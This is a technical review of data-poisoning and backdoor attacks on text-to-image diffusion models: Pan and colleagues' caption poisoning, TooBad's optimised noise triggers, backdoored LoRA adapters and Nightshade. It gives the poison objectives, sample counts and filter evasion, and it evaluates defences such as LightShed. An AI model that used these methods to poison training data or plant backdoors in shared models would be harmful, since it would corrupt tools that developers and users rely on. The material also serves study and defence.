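In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether a diffusion model is as easy to poison as the classifiers in *BadNets*. They point out that all four earlier attacks changed the training objective and that some also changed the noise or the generation process. Their attacker changes only the training set, and the victim trains with the ordinary loss.

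In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with captions such as "A photo of a garbage truck". They added a small patch to some pictures from the other nine classes and gave them the garbage-truck caption. The genuine pictures of garbage trucks had no patch. This is the same type of dirty-label poisoning as BadNets. The poisoning rate ranged from 1% to 20%.

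At a rate of 10%, the researchers generated 1,000 images with the garbage-truck prompt and sorted them with a separately trained classifier:

| Generated image | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong content, with the patch | 54% |
| Garbage truck, with the patch | 19.4% |
| Wrong content, without the patch | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, without the patch | 26.1% |

The first row shows the expected result of wrong captions. The second is stranger, because the model combined two things that never appeared together in training. Prompts for the other classes still produced images of normal quality.

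Altogether, 73.4% of the generated images had the patch, a higher share than in the training data. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. Only 10% of all training images had the patch, but comparing against that figure exaggerates the effect because the poisoned images all share the caption "garbage truck". If the ten classes are about the same size, roughly half of the training images with that caption had the patch, so the fair baseline is about 50%. The paper also makes this comparison and finds that the patch is more common in the generated images at every poisoning rate tested.

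At poisoning rates below 5%, most generated images with the patch still showed a garbage truck, but at 5% and above, most showed something else. When the researchers put the patch on pictures that already appeared more than once in the training set, the model copied training images more closely and produced more images with the wrong content.

This experiment shows that an attacker can corrupt a diffusion model without controlling its training. The attack is an early case of prompt-specific poisoning, the category that includes Nightshade, rather than a backdoor in the sense used so far. The patch is never part of the input, and the wrong images appear for anyone who asks for a garbage truck. Better evidence that a hidden trigger can enter through data alone comes from the BadT2I test without the regularisation loss and from the poisoned ControlNet training described in *Backdoors in Conditional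 Diffusion*.

Shan and colleagues were therefore right about what the earlier attackers were allowed to do, but that doesn't establish what a backdoor needs. Pan and colleagues don't settle how much poison an outsider would need in a full-sized collection, because they used ten classes with uniform captions and such a collection has hundreds of millions of scraped images.

### Fewer samples with the same access

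More recent work has sharply reduced the poisoning rate required. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) report a backdoor that works on CIFAR-10 when 0.2% of the training set, or about 100 images, is poisoned. Like BadDiffusion, it places the trigger in the starting noise.

Earlier attackers picked a trigger such as a stop sign arbitrarily. Truong and Le noticed that some triggers take much less training than others, and they search for a good one before they touch the model. Let M(ε + δ, t) be what the clean model has produced when it starts from noise with the trigger δ and has worked its way down to step t. They look for the δ that minimises the average of

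‖a(t) · h + b(t) · ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

The first two terms are the target image h with the normal amount of noise for that step. A good trigger therefore already pushes the clean model towards the target, so fine-tuning has less to change. The search also keeps the trigger faint and limits it to a fifth of the noise values, so the noise still looks random.

| Poisoning rate | TooBad | VillanDiffusion |
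|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% | 0% |
| 1% | 93% | 0% |
| 5% | 98% | 38% |
| 10% | 99% | 96% |

VillanDiffusion is a successor to BadDiffusion by the same researchers. The TooBad attack needed only three to five passes through the data with 5% of it poisoned, while older attacks needed 30 or more passes at double that rate. Three defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model detected none of the TooBad models. A low poisoning rate was not enough on an older type of diffusion model, where TooBad succeeded 69% of the time with a quarter of the data poisoned. The older attacks failed completely at that rate.

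The access requirements are the same as in 2022. The attacker in *TooBad* fine-tunes the model with VillanDiffusion's altered noising formula and then publishes it. She owns the training set and can poison as much of it as she likes. Truong and Le argue that a low poisoning rate makes the attack more practical because attackers can usually poison only a small part of the data, but that limit applies to outsiders. For this attacker, a low rate shortens training and keeps the model's ordinary images closer to the original's. Poisoning a hundred pictures in her own training set is therefore not comparable to poisoning a model through a hundred pictures on a public web page.

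The following table sets the attacks side by side.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What sets it off | Poison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues | Noising formula and loss | Image in the starting noise | 5% to 20% | Output close to target image |
| TrojDiff, Chen and colleagues | Noising, training and generation | Image in the starting noise | No meaningful rate | 79% to over 99% for classes |
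| Encoder attack, Struppek and colleagues | Weights of the text encoder | Look-alike letter, emoji or word | About 3,200 prompts | High similarity to target prompt |
| BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues | Loss, images and captions | Invisible character | 500 pairs for objects, half of them clean | 60% to 99% |
| Data-only attack, Pan and colleagues | Images and captions | Ordinary class prompt | 10% | 73% of images with the patch |
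| TooBad, Truong and Le | Noising formula and loss | Faint pattern in the starting noise | 0.2% to 1% | 68% to 93% |

### Why people hand over this access

An attacker can get pipeline access without a break-in, because users of image generators routinely download trained models from sites such as Hugging Face, and whoever publishes a model has had full control over its loss, noise and weights. Many of these models are third-party modifications of Stable Diffusion. Chou and colleagues mention Waifu Diffusion as an example of how common this is. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also copy a well-known model, tamper with it and publish it under a name or web address that resembles the original's.

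Further training by the user may not remove a backdoor. Zhai and colleagues kept fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data for 10,000 steps, more than twice as long as it took to plant the backdoor, and the trigger still produced the picture in the corner. The backdoor disappeared quickly when they put the trigger in front of ordinary captions during this training, but a user can do that only if she knows the trigger and where it belongs in the prompt.

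Many users add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to a model they already have instead of downloading a whole new one. A LoRA is a small file of changes to the weights that teaches the model a style or a character. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the file stores two thin tables, B and A, and the software uses W + BA in place of W. For a W of 1,000 by 1,000, B could be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000, so the file would store 16,000 numbers instead of a million. These files take little compute to make and are easy to share, and users often combine several from different strangers.

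An attacker who makes a LoRA has the same kind of power as one who tampers with the model itself, because a LoRA changes the weights directly. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes backdoored LoRA adapters disguised as harmless ones. It cites an earlier attack, LoBAM, which uses LoRA to target model merging, where users combine the weights of several models into one. Checking the base model's origin or checksum doesn't protect users from a poisoned adapter, because the base model is clean.

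Small fine-tuning jobs are also vulnerable to simple attacks. In personalisation, a user teaches a model a new subject, such as her own dog, from a few pictures. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on diffusion models, includes an attack that only replaces the personalised subject with a mismatched one. A handful of poisoned pictures can make up the whole training set, so the small number used is weak evidence of how many the attack would need in a large collection.

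### From a poisoned generator to a classifier

Developers sometimes train classifiers on generated images and use each prompt as the label. A poisoned generator can then pass a backdoor on to a classifier whose developer never saw the original poisoned data. In the garbage truck experiment, an image with the patch and the wrong content is labeled "garbage truck" because that was the prompt, which makes it the same kind of mislabeled, patched sample that BadNets uses to poison a classifier.

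Pan and colleagues tested this and presented the result mainly as good news. They trained one classifier directly on the poisoned photographs and another on the same number of images from the poisoned generator. They then measured how often the patch made each classifier predict the attacker's class. Caltech15 is a second set of photographs, with 15 classes. The table shows results for the two patches they used.

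| Dataset and patch | Poisoning rate | Trained on poisoned photographs | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, first patch | 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
| ImageNette, first patch | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, second patch | 5% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| Caltech15, first patch | 5% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, second patch | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, second patch | 5% | 95.9% | 64.8% |

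The generator weakened the backdoor in every case. At low poisoning rates, most generated images with the patch show a garbage truck, so their labels are correct. Turner and colleagues found that a trigger on correctly labelled images hardly works. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest passing suspect data through a diffusion model to clean it.

The result for the second patch on Caltech15 is a reason not to rely on this cleaning. Nearly half of the attacks survived, even though only 1% of the original photographs were poisoned. Cleaning also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 99.8% to about 91% on Caltech15 at that poisoning rate. A developer who trains on generated images for convenience may be replacing clean photographs with images that carry a backdoor.

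Trigger amplification makes poisoning easier to detect. Pan and colleagues ran three methods for detecting poisoned samples on the original photographs and on the generated images. All three did better on the generated images, though sometimes only slightly. With the second patch on ImageNette at a poisoning rate of 5%, one method's score rose from 0.87 to 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another method's score rose only from 0.56 to 0.77, which would still leave a developer with many false alarms or missed images.

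## Nightshade: corrupting what an image model draws for one word

Pan and colleagues showed that wrongly captioned photographs alone can make a diffusion model draw the wrong thing, but they used only ten classes of picture and poisoned at least 1% of the training set. Nightshade applies the same idea to general-purpose image generators and changes what they draw for one ordinary word, such as "dog". A University of Chicago team published it in 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They report that about 100 poisoned pictures are enough, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many clean pictures of dogs the model sees during the same training.

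### An attacker who can only post pictures

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training set, choosing both the image and the caption. She has no access to the rest of the training process or to the deployed model, but she has a copy of an open-source image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, to use as a surrogate model. Shan and colleagues argue that a typical internet user could meet these conditions, because developers train and update their models on pictures from the web.

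The attacker doesn't know which sites a developer will scrape, or when, so many of her pictures may never reach the training set. The sample counts in the experiments include only pictures that reach it. If a developer collected one in a hundred of her pictures, she would have to post 10,000 to get 100 into the training data.

The person poisoning the data may also be an artist. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a way for copyright owners to deter developers who ignore requests not to scrape their work, since compliance is voluntary and hard to verify. An earlier tool from the same group, Glaze, protects one artist's style against someone who fine-tunes a model on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures, most of them treated with the tool. Nightshade is meant to damage the general model that everyone uses, even though poisoned pictures are a tiny minority of its training data. The researchers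 released Nightshade as a free program, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

### Concept sparsity

An attacker who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, not the whole training set. To measure how many there are, Shan and colleagues counted how often each noun appears in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a popular collection of 600 million image-caption pairs. "Dog" appears in 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of nouns appear in less than 0.04%, a pattern the researchers call concept sparsity.

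Counting only a single word, such as "dog", misses some of the training images that compete with the poisoned ones, because a picture captioned "puppy" also teaches a model about dogs. The Nightshade paper therefore gives a second count that includes related words. Two words count as related if CLIP's text network gives them similar enough representations, with a cut-off based on the distances between known synonyms. The table shows both counts for some words that are common in prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

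| Word | Captions with the word | Captions with the word or a related one |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.22% | 1.69% |
| Portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| Dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| Fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% |
| Neon | 0.024% | 0.93% |
| Alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

Including related words barely changes the count for "fantasy" but raises that for "neon" almost fortyfold. Even with related words included, more than 92% of nouns each account for less than 0.2% of the collection.

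Even a small percentage of 600 million pictures is a lot, with about 240,000 for "fantasy" and 600,000 for "dog". Shan and colleagues say in their abstract that a concept generally has thousands of training samples, which may be true of rare nouns but isn't true of the words people usually put in prompts. They estimate that the pretrained models in their tests had learned each attacked concept from 986,000 clean samples on average. Concept sparsity means the attacker can ignore most of the training set, but it doesn't show that 100 samples will be enough.

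### Mislabelled pairs as a baseline

Before building Nightshade, the researchers tried plain dirty-label poisoning. The attacker picks a destination concept, such as "cat", and pairs captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats. On a web page, the caption is usually the alternative text, which browsers show only when a picture fails to load, so visitors would rarely notice the mismatch.

Shan and colleagues tested 121 concepts, 91 of them everyday objects and 30 art styles. They trained one type of model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, which took eight days per model on a single graphics processor. They also updated three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, the newer Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, each with 100,000 pairs from LAION plus the poison. An appendix gives the number of pairs as 50,000, and the paper does not explain the difference.

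To measure success, the researchers generated 1,000 images per concept from a simple prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and classified them with CLIP. The attack counted as successful if CLIP labeled the image as anything other than a dog, even if the label wasn't the attacker's target, a cat. Images from clean models were also mislabeled up to 8% of the time, so success rates that low could occur without any attack. In a separate study, 185 people judged how well the images matched their prompts.

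| Training | Mislabelled pairs | Success, CLIP | Success, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on 1 million pairs | 500 | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch on 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 92% | 98% |
| Update of a pretrained model | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| Update of a pretrained model | 1,000 | over 90% | over 90% |

In the models trained from scratch, each concept had an average of 2,260 clean samples, including those for related words. The 500 mislabelled pairs were 0.05% of the training set but about 18% of the data on the attacked concept.

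Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style affects the whole picture and an object only part of it. Among the 15 objects compared, rarer ones were also easier to corrupt. An object's frequency in the training data predicted success better when related words were counted along with its name. This supports the idea that poison competes with all the clean data on a concept, whatever word the caption uses.

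The baseline has two weaknesses. It takes hundreds of samples, and anyone who compares a picture with its caption can see that they don't match.

### How Nightshade gets more out of each sample

Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, angle and background, and many of their captions mention the dog only in passing. During training, these examples push the model's weights in partly conflicting directions, which slows learning. An attacker can make her samples consistent with one another, which gives each one more influence.

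Nightshade does this with both captions and images. The attacker uses the surrogate's text encoder to find captions that are mainly about dogs, and she uses cats as the destination for every sample. She generates the cat pictures, called anchor images, by prompting the surrogate with "a photo of a cat". Anchor images show cats as the model has already learned to draw them, so they are more consistent than photographs from many sources.

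The samples described so far are still dirty-label. To hide the mismatch between caption and image, the attacker takes the real photograph of a dog that matches each caption and alters it slightly until its features resemble those of an anchor image. She does not release the anchor images themselves. This method applies the feature collision from *Poison Frogs* to captioned images.

Let x be the photograph of the dog, a the anchor image, δ the alteration and F the surrogate's feature extractor. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

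‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖², subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here ‖δ‖ measures how different the altered picture would look to a person, using a standard measure called LPIPS, and p is the largest difference allowed. In practice, the program minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

The second term is zero as long as the alteration stays within the limit. With p set to 0.07, the value in the tests, an alteration of 0.05 adds no penalty, while one of 0.09 adds 0.02α. The program can therefore alter the picture right up to the limit to move its features towards the cat's, whereas the formula in *Poison Frogs* penalised every change to a pixel. Each picture took about 94 seconds on one graphics card, so 100 would take about two and a half hours.

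The attack works on latent diffusion models because they learn from a compressed version of each picture. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that the relevant features are those of this compressed version. A person sees a dog with a truthful caption, so the sample can be clean-label to them, but the model receives something closer to a compressed cat captioned "dog", which is nearly a dirty-label sample.

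Ding and colleagues point out that developers also keep the compressing network fixed while they train the rest of the generator. In *Poison Frogs*, a single poisoned frog image stopped working once training could change how the network computed its features. Training a latent diffusion model can't change how the compressing network computes its features, which probably helps Nightshade.

Altering a picture's features does not by itself make the attack efficient. When Shan and colleagues made the poison with Glaze, which also alters features, they needed 800 samples, about as many as with mislabelled pairs. Much of Nightshade's advantage therefore seems to come from its focused captions and consistent anchor images.

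### What 50 or 200 samples did

The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 Nightshade samples. With 200, it succeeded more than 84% of the time on all four types of model. Shan and colleagues estimated that a successful attack needs about 100 samples, less than a fifth as many as an attack using mislabelled pairs.

Even fewer poisoned samples were enough to lower image quality. Some images from the poisoned models still counted as correct, but they were often malformed, like a dog with six legs. Study participants considered only 40% of these images usable at 25 poisoned samples and 20% at 50.

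The attack also worked on complex prompts. On SDXL with 200 poisoned samples, it succeeded 89–91% of the time across more than 300 prompts per concept, such as prompts for a dog in a rainforest, a dog seen from behind, a blue dog or a dog in the style of Van Gogh. It also worked more than 80% of the time on prompts of over 30 words.

These rates count any wrong picture as a success, so they don't show how often the model drew the attacker's chosen destination, though the published examples show that it sometimes did. The researchers also looked at cross-attention maps, which show the parts of an image that the model associates with a word. After poisoning, the map for "hat" was shaped like a banana and the map for "handbag" like a fork, as the attacker intended. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the model learns the new association rather than only losing the old one.

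In the main experiments, the surrogate is a clean copy of the model under attack. The researchers also tried every combination of surrogate and attacked model among the four model types, with 200 poisoned samples.

| Surrogate | From-scratch victim | Stable Diffusion 2 victim | SDXL victim | DeepFloyd victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
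| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The lowest rate is 72%, whereas the clean-label attacks on classifiers that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different design. This may be partly because some of these image generators are closely related. Stable Diffusion 2 compresses pictures with the same encoder as version 1, according to Ding and colleagues, and SDXL uses a retrained network of the same design. Transfer between these models is therefore weak evidence about a company's private model, whose encoder might be quite different.

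### How many clean dogs the poison competes with

If "dog" is as common in an update of 100,000 pairs as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of the clean pairs mention dogs, so 100 poisoned samples would match them in number. With 50 samples, the poison would be a third of the dog pairs, and with 200 it would be two-thirds. If the updates had 50,000 pairs, as the appendix says, 100 poisoned samples would outnumber the clean dog pairs two to one. Pictures of puppies and other related subjects would add to the relevant clean data, but the attacker would still have far less of it to overcome than the size of the original training set suggests.

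In models trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues measured directly how clean data affects the attack. They added more clean samples related to the attacked concept and looked for the number of poisoned samples that gave a success rate above 90%. That number grew linearly:

poisoned samples needed ≈ 0.02 × clean samples related to the concept

An attacker would therefore need about 200 poison samples against 10,000 clean ones and 2,000 against 100,000. The formula gives 45 for the average of 2,260 clean samples in the first experiment and 12,000 for the 600,000 dog pictures in LAION-Aesthetic.

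The figure of 12,000 is an untested extrapolation. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a dissertation that includes the Nightshade work, plots the relationship only for 5,000 to 100,000 clean samples, so 600,000 is six times the largest number tested. The 45 figure is also outside the plotted range and looks slightly too low, because 50 samples gave a success rate of only 70–80% in the main tests.

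If the 2% rule did hold at that scale, 12,000 would be a minimum, because the 600,000 clean pictures include only those with "dog" in the caption, and the rule also counts pictures captioned with related words. The next table applies the rule to other concepts, using the broader counts from LAION-Aesthetic.

| Concept | Related clean samples among 600 million | Poisoned samples at 2% |
|---|---|---|
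| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Fantasy | 282,000 | 5,640 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Night | 10.1 million | about 203,000 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

Only "alien" falls within the tested range of clean samples, and even there the whole training set would be hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiment. The numbers also depend on the size of LAION-Aesthetics, which Ding and colleagues describe as having 120 million pairs, a fifth of the figure in the Nightshade paper. At that size, with the same share of dogs, the attacker would need 2,400 samples instead of 12,000.

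Twelve thousand samples would still be only 0.002% of 600 million, far below the 5% that Shan and colleagues cited for backdoors in classifiers. Getting them into the training set could be hard, though. Of the 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M that Carlini and colleagues could have controlled for 60 dollars a year, only about 41 would have a caption that mentions a dog, if "dog" is as common there. An attacker who posts her own pictures can write the captions herself but can't be sure that anyone will collect them.

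Updates to a pretrained model give an attacker a better opportunity. Those models had already been trained on 986,000 clean samples. Two per cent of that would be nearly 20,000, yet 100 to 200 poisoned samples were enough. The clean data in the current round of training evidently matters much more than the data from earlier rounds. If a developer often updates a model with small batches of new pictures from the web, the model could therefore be vulnerable each time. Mixing old, trusted pictures into every update would presumably make the attack harder.

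Later training on clean data weakens the poison slowly. The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then continued training it on 200,000 clean pairs, and the attack still worked 84% of the time. If 0.1% of those pairs showed a concept like "dog", the model would have seen only about 200 clean pictures of it, fewer than the 500 poisoned samples.

### Spread to related words

Poisoning "dog" also affects words with similar meanings, such as "puppy", so replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' prompts wouldn't help a developer who discovered the poison much. Shan and colleagues measured this spread on SDXL, grouping concepts by how far their representations in the model's text encoder were from the poisoned word's.

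| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of concepts | Success, 100 samples | Success, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The distance from "dog" is 1.9 to "puppy", 3.5 to "husky" and 6.2 to "wolf". The rates in the last row are no higher than a clean model's error rate, so the attack does not affect distant concepts.

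Some of the damage reaches words that often occur in the same context as the poisoned word, even though they are not close to it in the text encoder. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", prompts for a dragon or for a painting by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan also produced wrong images, while prompts for a chair or a painting by Van Gogh did not. In a larger test, they poisoned art styles and prompted for paintings by 195 artists known for those styles, without naming the style. With 200 samples, the attack worked on the artists' names at least 91% of the time on every type of model. Choosing captions that mention related words as well as the target increased the spread by up to 11 percentage points and barely weakened the attack on the target.

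Separate attacks can also combine. When one attack made the model draw cats for "dog" and another made it use impressionism for "fantasy art", the prompt "a dog in fantasy art style" produced a cat in an impressionist style.

The spread makes the poison harder to avoid but easier to notice, because more users get wrong pictures. That may be an advantage for an artist who wants to deter scraping. Artists who act separately could weaken the attack, because Nightshade relies on samples that all push the model towards the same wrong concept. If one artist turned dogs into cats and another turned them into handbags, their samples would probably interfere with each other. Shan and colleagues suggest that copyright owners might coordinate their choice of concepts.

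### Prompts in other languages

The poison can also affect people who write prompts in another language. In a 2026 conference poster, *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, Kakebayashi and Mori poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL with English captions, then translated the test prompts into nine other languages. They used mislabelled image-caption pairs, like those in the baseline above, rather than Nightshade's altered images. Each model trained on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs and up to 1,000 poisoned ones. The experiments used four pairs of concepts, such as "dog" and "cat" or "panda" and "sheep".

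On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack worked better in all nine languages than in English. With 250 poisoned samples, its success rate passed 50% in Indonesian and Japanese. On SDXL, Spanish and Portuguese were close to English, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish were again much more vulnerable.

Kakebayashi and Mori found that the attack's success correlated strongly with a language's distance from English, which they calculated from word order, geography and ancestry (r = 0.86). They found no significant correlation with the amount of training data in each language. With so few languages, the correlation with distance is by itself only modest evidence of a cause.

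The researchers suspected the text encoder, whose training data was mostly English. Ideally, an encoder gives "a photo of a dog" and its Japanese translation similar representations. When they plotted the representations, the Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish prompts formed groups apart from the same prompts in other languages.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the encoder. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on a million samples each in Indonesian and Japanese, then repeated the attack with 100 poisoned pairs. Training only the text encoder lowered the success rate from 29.8% to 0.8% in Indonesian and from 24.9% to 1.2% in Japanese, which brought both close to the English rate. Training only the part that removes noise left the Indonesian rate at 15.6%. Since both versions used the same new data, the encoder seems to be the main cause. However, this remedy needs separate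 training data for each language, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would work against Nightshade's stronger samples.

### Poisoning hundreds of words at once

A single Nightshade attack does not affect unrelated words, but many attacks on the same model can ruin its images for every prompt. Shan and colleagues poisoned an increasing number of randomly chosen nouns in SDXL, using 100 samples for each. They used CLIP to measure how well the images matched their prompts, and a standard metric, FID, to measure how much the images differed statistically from real photographs.

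| Model | Match with prompt (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 words poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 words poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 words poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 words poisoned, the model did worse than a generator from 2017, and with 500 it was close to producing random noise. Prompts for a person, a painting or a seashell failed even though nobody had poisoned those words.

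This result takes many more poisoned samples than an attack on one word. A hundred samples for each of 250 words is 25,000 samples, which is 20% of the training data if the update also had 100,000 clean pairs, or a third if it had only 50,000. Shan and colleagues cited the same 20% rate for indiscriminate attacks on classifiers, which they contrasted with their own attack. Similar damage to the model trained from scratch took 500 poisoned words, but the 50,000 poisoned samples were only about 5% of its training data.

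Ding and colleagues, a group that includes several of Nightshade's developers, tried to explain the collapse by studying cross-attention, the part of the network that connects words with image content. One false connection is no harder to learn than a true one, so a model can learn to connect "dog" with pictures of cats and keep its other connections intact. Hundreds of unrelated false connections conflict with each other and with the clean data. The researchers conjecture that the model then learns a kind of average of the conflicting pictures, which doesn't show anything recognizable.

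To put a number on this, they define the alignment difficulty of a training set with N pairs of image xᵢ and caption yᵢ as

(α/N) · Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σᵢ Σₖ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

D is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption. The second compares each image-caption pair with every other pair in the set and grows when two images look alike but their captions don't, or the other way round. The constant α sets the weight of each term and was 0.8 in the main tests. For a simplified case in which concepts are completely distinct, Ding and colleagues prove that an attacker can arrange the poison so that the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They can't calculate the point at which a model will collapse.

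They tested the idea by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with only 40 poisoned samples per word. "Accuracy" in the table is how often images generated from unpoisoned words matched their prompts, as measured with CLIP.

| Poisoned words | Poisoning rate | Difficulty, mislabelled | Accuracy, mislabelled | Difficulty, Nightshade | Accuracy, Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90% | 0.441 | 90% |
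| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 66% | 0.446 | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 44% | 0.453 | 63% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34% | 0.465 | 55% |

Within each kind of poison, accuracy falls as difficulty rises, as the theory predicts, but difficulty values aren't comparable between the two kinds. With 500 words poisoned by Nightshade, difficulty was slightly lower than with 100 mislabelled words, yet accuracy was 11 points lower. This is probably because the researchers calculated the distances with CLIP, while Nightshade alters the features of a different network. CLIP still represents a poisoned image of a dog mostly as a dog, so the measure underestimates the mismatch between image and caption for the image generator.

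The number of concepts in the training data also matters. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the model never collapsed. With eight classes mislabelled, it still drew the other two correctly 87% of the time, presumably because ten connections are easy to learn even when most are corrupted. The researchers then took a model trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, fine-tuned it on samples from 100 of them, and tested it on every class. With 50 of the 100 classes poisoned, accuracy for the unpoisoned classes fell from 74% to 57%. With all 100 poisoned, accuracy for the other 900 fell to 19%.

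Further training on clean data only partly repaired the collapsed model. Ding and colleagues took the Stable Diffusion model in which Nightshade had poisoned 500 words and fine-tuned it on 30,000 clean pairs. Accuracy over all words rose from 57% to 73%, compared with 90% before the attack, and most of the gain came from the first 10,000 pairs. They conclude that a developer would do better to return to a copy saved before the poisoning.

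## Filtering out Nightshade images: alignment checks, new captions and LightShed

A developer can repair a poisoned model by returning to a copy saved before the poisoning, as Ding and colleagues recommend, but must still keep the same images out of the next round of training. Shan and colleagues considered five ways to filter out Nightshade images, but none was reliable enough to stop the attack. In 2025 another group built LightShed, a detector that found nearly every Nightshade image. They trained it on examples that anyone can make with the free program artists use.

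### The checks that Nightshade passed

In one check, the developer runs every sample through a trusted clean model and discards those with the highest loss, because poisoned samples are hard for such a model to predict. Against Nightshade, this caught 47% of the poisoned samples (recall), and 73% of the samples it discarded were poisoned (precision). Scraped collections also contain many clean pictures with vague or odd captions, which have a high loss too.

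That recall is too low to stop the attack. If a training set contained 200 Nightshade samples, about 106 would remain after filtering, and Shan and colleagues estimated that about 100 are enough for it to work. Precision would probably also be lower in practice, because it depends on the share of poisoned images in the test set. Nearly all the images in a real collection are clean, so most of the discarded ones would be clean too.

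Another check uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, and discards the worst matches. On plain mislabelled pairs, it had 91% precision and 89% recall. An attacker with 750 such pairs would be left with about 83, far fewer than the several hundred the attack needs. On Nightshade images, precision fell to 63% and recall to 47%, because CLIP still represents the altered photograph mostly as a dog, which matches the caption.

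Even both filters together might not stop the attack. If each independently missed 53% of the poison samples, about 56 of 200 would pass both, and in the main experiments 50 poison samples gave the attack a success rate of 70–80%.

New captions fail for much the same reason. The developer throws away every scraped caption and uses BLIP, a model that describes pictures, to write new ones. This fixes the caption when someone has labelled a picture of a cat "dog". But when BLIP is given a Nightshade picture of a dog, it often recognises the dog and writes "dog" again, which restores the poisoned pair. Recaptioning lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points.

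A developer could also watch for a sudden increase in pictures of one concept. A hundred extra pictures of dogs might stand out in a small update that normally has a hundred, but not among the 600,000 in LAION-Aesthetic. Concepts also become more or less common with news and fashion, and detecting an increase wouldn't show which of the new pictures were poisoned.

The remaining check discards samples with unusual gradients, which are the changes that training on each sample would make to the model's weights. It detected less than 32% of the poison samples. Nightshade's samples are designed to be consistent with one another, so they probably don't look like outliers.

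### LightShed

CLIP and BLIP respond to what a picture shows, which Nightshade barely changes. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) looked for the alteration itself. Nightshade is free to download, so they could run it on clean pictures to get pairs that differ only in what the program added. They trained a model on both versions, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* The alteration looks different in every picture, but the same process produces it each time and leaves patterns a model can learn.

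The trained model first decides whether a picture contains such an alteration, then estimates the alteration and subtracts it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), a study that ran LightShed on pictures treated with Nightshade, Glaze or both, explains that the model suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the patterns left by the tools. If x is the treated picture and δ̂ is the estimated alteration, the cleaned picture is

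x − δ̂

The closer the estimate is to the real alteration, the closer the result is to the artist's original.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate it would miss about one poisoned picture in 5,000, so if an attacker put 200 into a training set, filtering with LightShed would usually remove them all.

These figures measure detection, which is all a developer needs to protect a model, since she can discard the flagged images. Artists might welcome that, because the developer then doesn't train on their pictures. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removes the poison effectively, which is worse for artists because it would let a developer train on their pictures.

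LightShed also works to some extent on other tools, and a single model can recognise images altered by several of them, including Glaze. But it has to be trained on examples, which are easy to make because tools meant for artists have to be available to download. An attacker who wrote a program and kept it private would be harder to catch, because the developer couldn't use it to make training images.

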